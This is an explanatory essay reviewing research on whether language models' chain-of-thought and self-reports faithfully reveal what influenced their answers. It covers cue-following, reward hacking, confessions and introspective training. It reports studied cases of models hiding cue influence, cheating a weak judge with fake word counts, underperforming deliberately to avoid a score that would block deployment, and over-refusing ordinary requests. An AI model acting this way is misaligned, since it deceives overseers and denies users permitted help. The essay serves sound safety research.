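Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply this idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one of their examples, a woman has eaten the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it for the morning. She asks whether this was wrong and adds that she thinks the answer is no. The training has five steps:

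1. The researchers make a changed version of the question, here by leaving out the woman's opinion.
2. They run the model on both versions. GPT-OSS 120B answers "no" when it sees her opinion and "yes" when it doesn't.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed version.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to admit the influence. It gets up to ten attempts to write something from which the simulator predicts correctly.
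5. Training makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more probable and reasoning that led to wrong ones less probable.

The researchers repeat this for up to six rounds. The score for one piece of reasoning is

F = 1 if g(x, r, a, x′) = a′, and 0 otherwise

where x is the original question, r the reasoning and a the answer. The changed question is x′, the model's real answer to it is a′, and g is the simulator's prediction. Hase and Potts also have the simulator predict without seeing the reasoning:

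F₀ = 1 if g(x, a, x′) = a′, and 0 otherwise

The difference F − F₀ is 1 when the reasoning corrects a prediction that would have been wrong, and −1 when it makes wrong a prediction that would have been right. Training gives extra weight to both kinds of case.

Before training, GPT-OSS noted the woman's opinion but justified its answer by reasoning that eating the doughnut was a minor matter, without admitting that her opinion had influenced it. After training, it called the act inconsiderate and wrote that it would normally answer "yes", but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered "no". Its reason was no better than before, but it now stated that reason openly.

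### Planted cues and other changes

The method worked well on planted cues and much less well elsewhere. The cue scores in the table are geometric means of recall and specificity.

| | Measure | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, cues in exam questions | Geometric mean | up about 35 points |
| GPT-OSS 120B, cues in four other sets of questions | Geometric mean | up 31 to 48 points |
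| GPT-OSS 120B, general changes to the question | Simulator's accuracy | up about 2 points |
| Qwen3-235B, cues in favour of an answer | Geometric mean | 34% to 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, cues against an answer | Geometric mean | 53% to 57% |

On logic problems, the share of real influences that the reasoning revealed rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Without the reasoning, the simulator did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from a change in the answers. The models also improved on six kinds of cue they hadn't seen in training.

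For the general changes, a language model wrote a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. The researchers kept only questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. On two of the four question sets, reading the reasoning became slightly more useful. The simulator's advantage from reading it rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one set and from 1.5 to 3 on the other. On the remaining two, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict. On general exam questions, it didn't improve.

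The 35-point gain for planted cues is in the geometric mean and the 2-point gain for general changes is in accuracy, although the paper's abstract calls both accuracy. Suppose a cue changes 20% of answers, and training raises recall from 25% to 81% with no false alarms. The geometric mean rises by 40 points, from 50% to 90%, but accuracy rises by only 11, from 85% to 96%. The gap between planted cues and general changes is therefore smaller than it looks, but still large.

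### Why unplanned causes are harder

A planted cue makes a decision easier to explain because the cue is usually the one odd thing in the prompt, and the instructions for rewriting the reasoning specify what to admit. When a hiring model reads a real CV, dozens of details might matter, and nobody can tell it which one to mention.

In one experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. It ended up guessing which cue to discuss. If it wrote about a comment marking the correct answer and the changed question quoted a professor, its reasoning didn't help the simulator. The cue hadn't influenced the original answer, so this wasn't exactly a failure to report a reason. But the same difficulty may explain some of the weak results on general changes, which are also hard to anticipate.

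The result for cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect, is more worrying. These cues changed Qwen's answers almost as often as cues in favour did (18% versus 22%). The researchers trained the model on the same four cues that they later tested. It learned the training questions perfectly but barely improved on new ones, so a failure to transfer between kinds of cue can't explain the result. Hase and Potts suggest that it may reflect language models' known trouble with negation. A company that wants to know what counted against a rejected candidate can't assume that success with cues like the woman's opinion will carry over.

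Rewarding explanations for revealing what influenced an answer can also make the decisions worse. Without the reasoning, the simulator rarely guesses that a cue changed the answer. The reasoning can therefore correct a prediction mainly when the model has followed the cue, so a large bonus for these corrections also reinforces following cues. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

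### Training a model to name the cue

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted a model to admit to cheating even if later training rewarded it for cheating. They looked for questions on which a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but was not mentioned in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 then took the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent and edited it to mention the cue and give the cued answer. The researchers trained Llama on the edited reasoning for two kinds of cue.

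The researchers then gave the model reward training with seven kinds of cue, all pointing to wrong answers. The model earned a point for giving the cued answer, regardless of its reasoning. For comparison, they gave the same training to an unprepared copy and to a copy they had first trained to ignore cues. The table shows the results for the five kinds of cue that weren't part of the preparation.

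| After reward training | Follows the cue | Names it when it does | Follows it without naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Trained to name cues | over 99% | 94% | 6% |

Training a model to ignore cues gave the best result before the model was rewarded for cheating and the worst result afterwards. The model trained to name cues did so 43% of the time before reward training, up from 8% originally. Reward training then more than doubled that rate, even though the reward didn't depend on the explanations. Turpin and colleagues think that discussing the cue first made it easier for the model to reach the cued answer. If so, the reward reinforced both naming the cue and cheating.

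The 6% in the last column doesn't show how much reward training changed the model's decisions. Before training, the model followed cues only about a tenth of the time, and afterwards it almost always followed them. The justification gap, the share of answers in which it followed a cue without naming it, was about 6% both times.

The high rate of naming is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a model that follows every cue can report its reasons correctly by always saying that it did. Turpin and colleagues therefore looked at earlier stages of training, when the model still resisted some cues. They scored the model by averaging recall and specificity, which gives 50% to a model that always or never names the cue. The model scored 68% before reward training and peaked at 77%, then fell to 57% as it began to name the cue almost every time.

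The model's admissions also became less informative. At first, many included the answer it would have given without the cue, but later most only mentioned the cue, as in "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The model sometimes used similar phrases on ordinary questions that contained no cue. A model can therefore learn to mention whatever usually matters in its training, which would not help a candidate who was rejected for an unusual reason.

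Hase and Potts compared the two methods on GPT-OSS 120B. Their method raised the geometric mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for Turpin and colleagues' method. However, Hase and Potts didn't add a reward for cheating afterwards, and the earlier method was meant to resist that pressure.

### Confessions with their own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions without rewarding the model for looking good. After answering a request, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate report, called a confession, that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer.

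In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Like the 6% above, this is a share of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be about 7% if the model misbehaved in 60% of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%.

The reward model can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to write false confessions that score well. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth will usually be easier than lying convincingly. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the model gets more reward on average by using the trick. If the confession's judge would accept a false denial half the time, the model gets more reward for confessing as long as the judge accepts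 true confessions more than half the time. The judge should do so, because the model can point to the trick in its own code.

An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write letters in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model became more likely to confess to breaking the rule, until it confessed almost every time.

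The argument is weaker for hidden influences. When a model confesses to a problem with a sentence's length, the judge can count the words, but it has nothing similar to check when the model confesses that a candidate's name influenced a rejection. Unlike Counterfactual Simulation Training, confession training also doesn't give the judge a record of what the model would have done with a different name.

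Follow-up results from Barak and colleagues fit this concern. In a newer training run, the model's confessions improved at admitting that bad behaviour had broken an instruction, but they got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not clearly say it had done so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment. In many tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read the confession also did worse than one that read the chain of thought. Because a confession follows a fixed form, it may also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

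Confessions also don't remove the incentive to misbehave. In the hiring example, a model that used the manager's note would keep its accuracy reward of 0.9 and could earn a second reward for confessing. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

### Changing the decisions to fit the explanation

An explanation of behaviour can become more accurate through a change in either the explanation or the behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handles certain kinds of request and sent it such a request in a separate conversation. Llama's stated rule was not to respond to requests that invoke stereotypes, but it complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. The researchers could make its rule and behaviour consistent by training it either to state a looser rule or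 to refuse the request.

| | Untrained | Explanations updated | Behaviour updated | Both updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests that its stated rule implies it should | 36% | 92% | 62% | 91% |
| Help from the stated rule in predicting refusals | −0.09 | 0.81 | −0.29 | 0.66 |
| Success of attempts to get harmful answers | 15% | a smaller fall | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The second row measures how much the rule helps another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to predict what Llama will do:

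help = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A score of 1 means that the rule removes every error, and a negative score means that Gemini does better without it.

Updating the behaviour made the model much safer, but it also raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%. The stated rules also became a worse guide for Gemini, although a panel of Llama judges found that the responses fitted them better. The rules were probably vague enough for Gemini and Llama to read them differently. In early versions of the training, the model often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, but that principle is compatible with almost any behaviour.

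Pres and colleagues also trained a comparison model by having a judge score its responses without seeing any stated rule. The comparison model scored slightly above 62% on the test in the first row, so the stated rules may have contributed little to the improvement in the main model's behaviour.

Whether a change in decisions counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. If a company wants to know how its current hiring model works, the change is a failure because the explanation now describes a different model. But the change may be a success if the company wants the model's decisions to be based on its stated reasons.

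Suppose the model's explanations cite long career gaps as the reason for rejections, but applicants' names sometimes decide the outcome. The model can become more predictable by mentioning names in its explanations, by ignoring names, or by rejecting everyone with a long gap. Advocates of justifiable decisions hope it will ignore names. Rejecting everyone with a long gap would also make the stated reason real, but it would exclude people who spent that time on a relevant degree.

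A reward for predictability can't distinguish these outcomes, and it favours simple rules. A model that says it refuses every request and then refuses them all is perfectly consistent, so Pres and colleagues had to add a penalty for needless refusals. They also warn that the training may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. A recruiter who had to make every decision predictable from a short statement might likewise stop using judgment that she can't easily describe.

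### Measuring which one changed

A tester can find out whether training changed the explanations or the decisions by keeping the old model and scoring both sets of explanations against both sets of decisions. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the effects of edits 60% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. The table shows the scores to expect if only the explanations or only the decisions changed.

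| | Old explanations, new decisions | New explanations, old decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the explanations changed | 60% | 85% |
| Only the decisions changed | 85% | 60% |

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used part of this method. They trained Qwen3-8B to describe how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using a fixed set of correct statements about the original model. A penalty discouraged its answers from changing during training, but some changed anyway. They then compared its new statements with both its original and its current behaviour.

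Where the old and current behaviour differed, the statements matched the current behaviour in 79% of cases with exam hints, 82% with moral judgments and 63% with refusals. This is surprising because all the training examples described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the answers drifted further and the statements fitted the old behaviour better. So a model's reports can change along with its decisions, at least when the changes are modest and the reports concern one familiar kind of cue. If the explanations fit only the old decisions, the model may have memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

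A developer who wants to improve only the reports can use such a penalty to keep the decisions nearly the same. Karvonen and colleagues did this when they trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits. The penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but didn't make its predictions more accurate. They suggest adding this kind of training at the end of a model's development, when its behaviour is otherwise settled.

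If the decisions did change, the tester still has to check whether the stated reasons now cause them. New decisions may fit the old explanations better just because the model has become more rigid. The tester can check for this with Hase and Potts's simulator that has no access to the reasoning, since rigid decisions are easier to predict without an explanation. The tester can also replace the stated reason with neutral filler, as in the earlier career-gap example. If this affects the decisions no more than replacing an irrelevant sentence does, training may have changed the decisions and the explanations separately.
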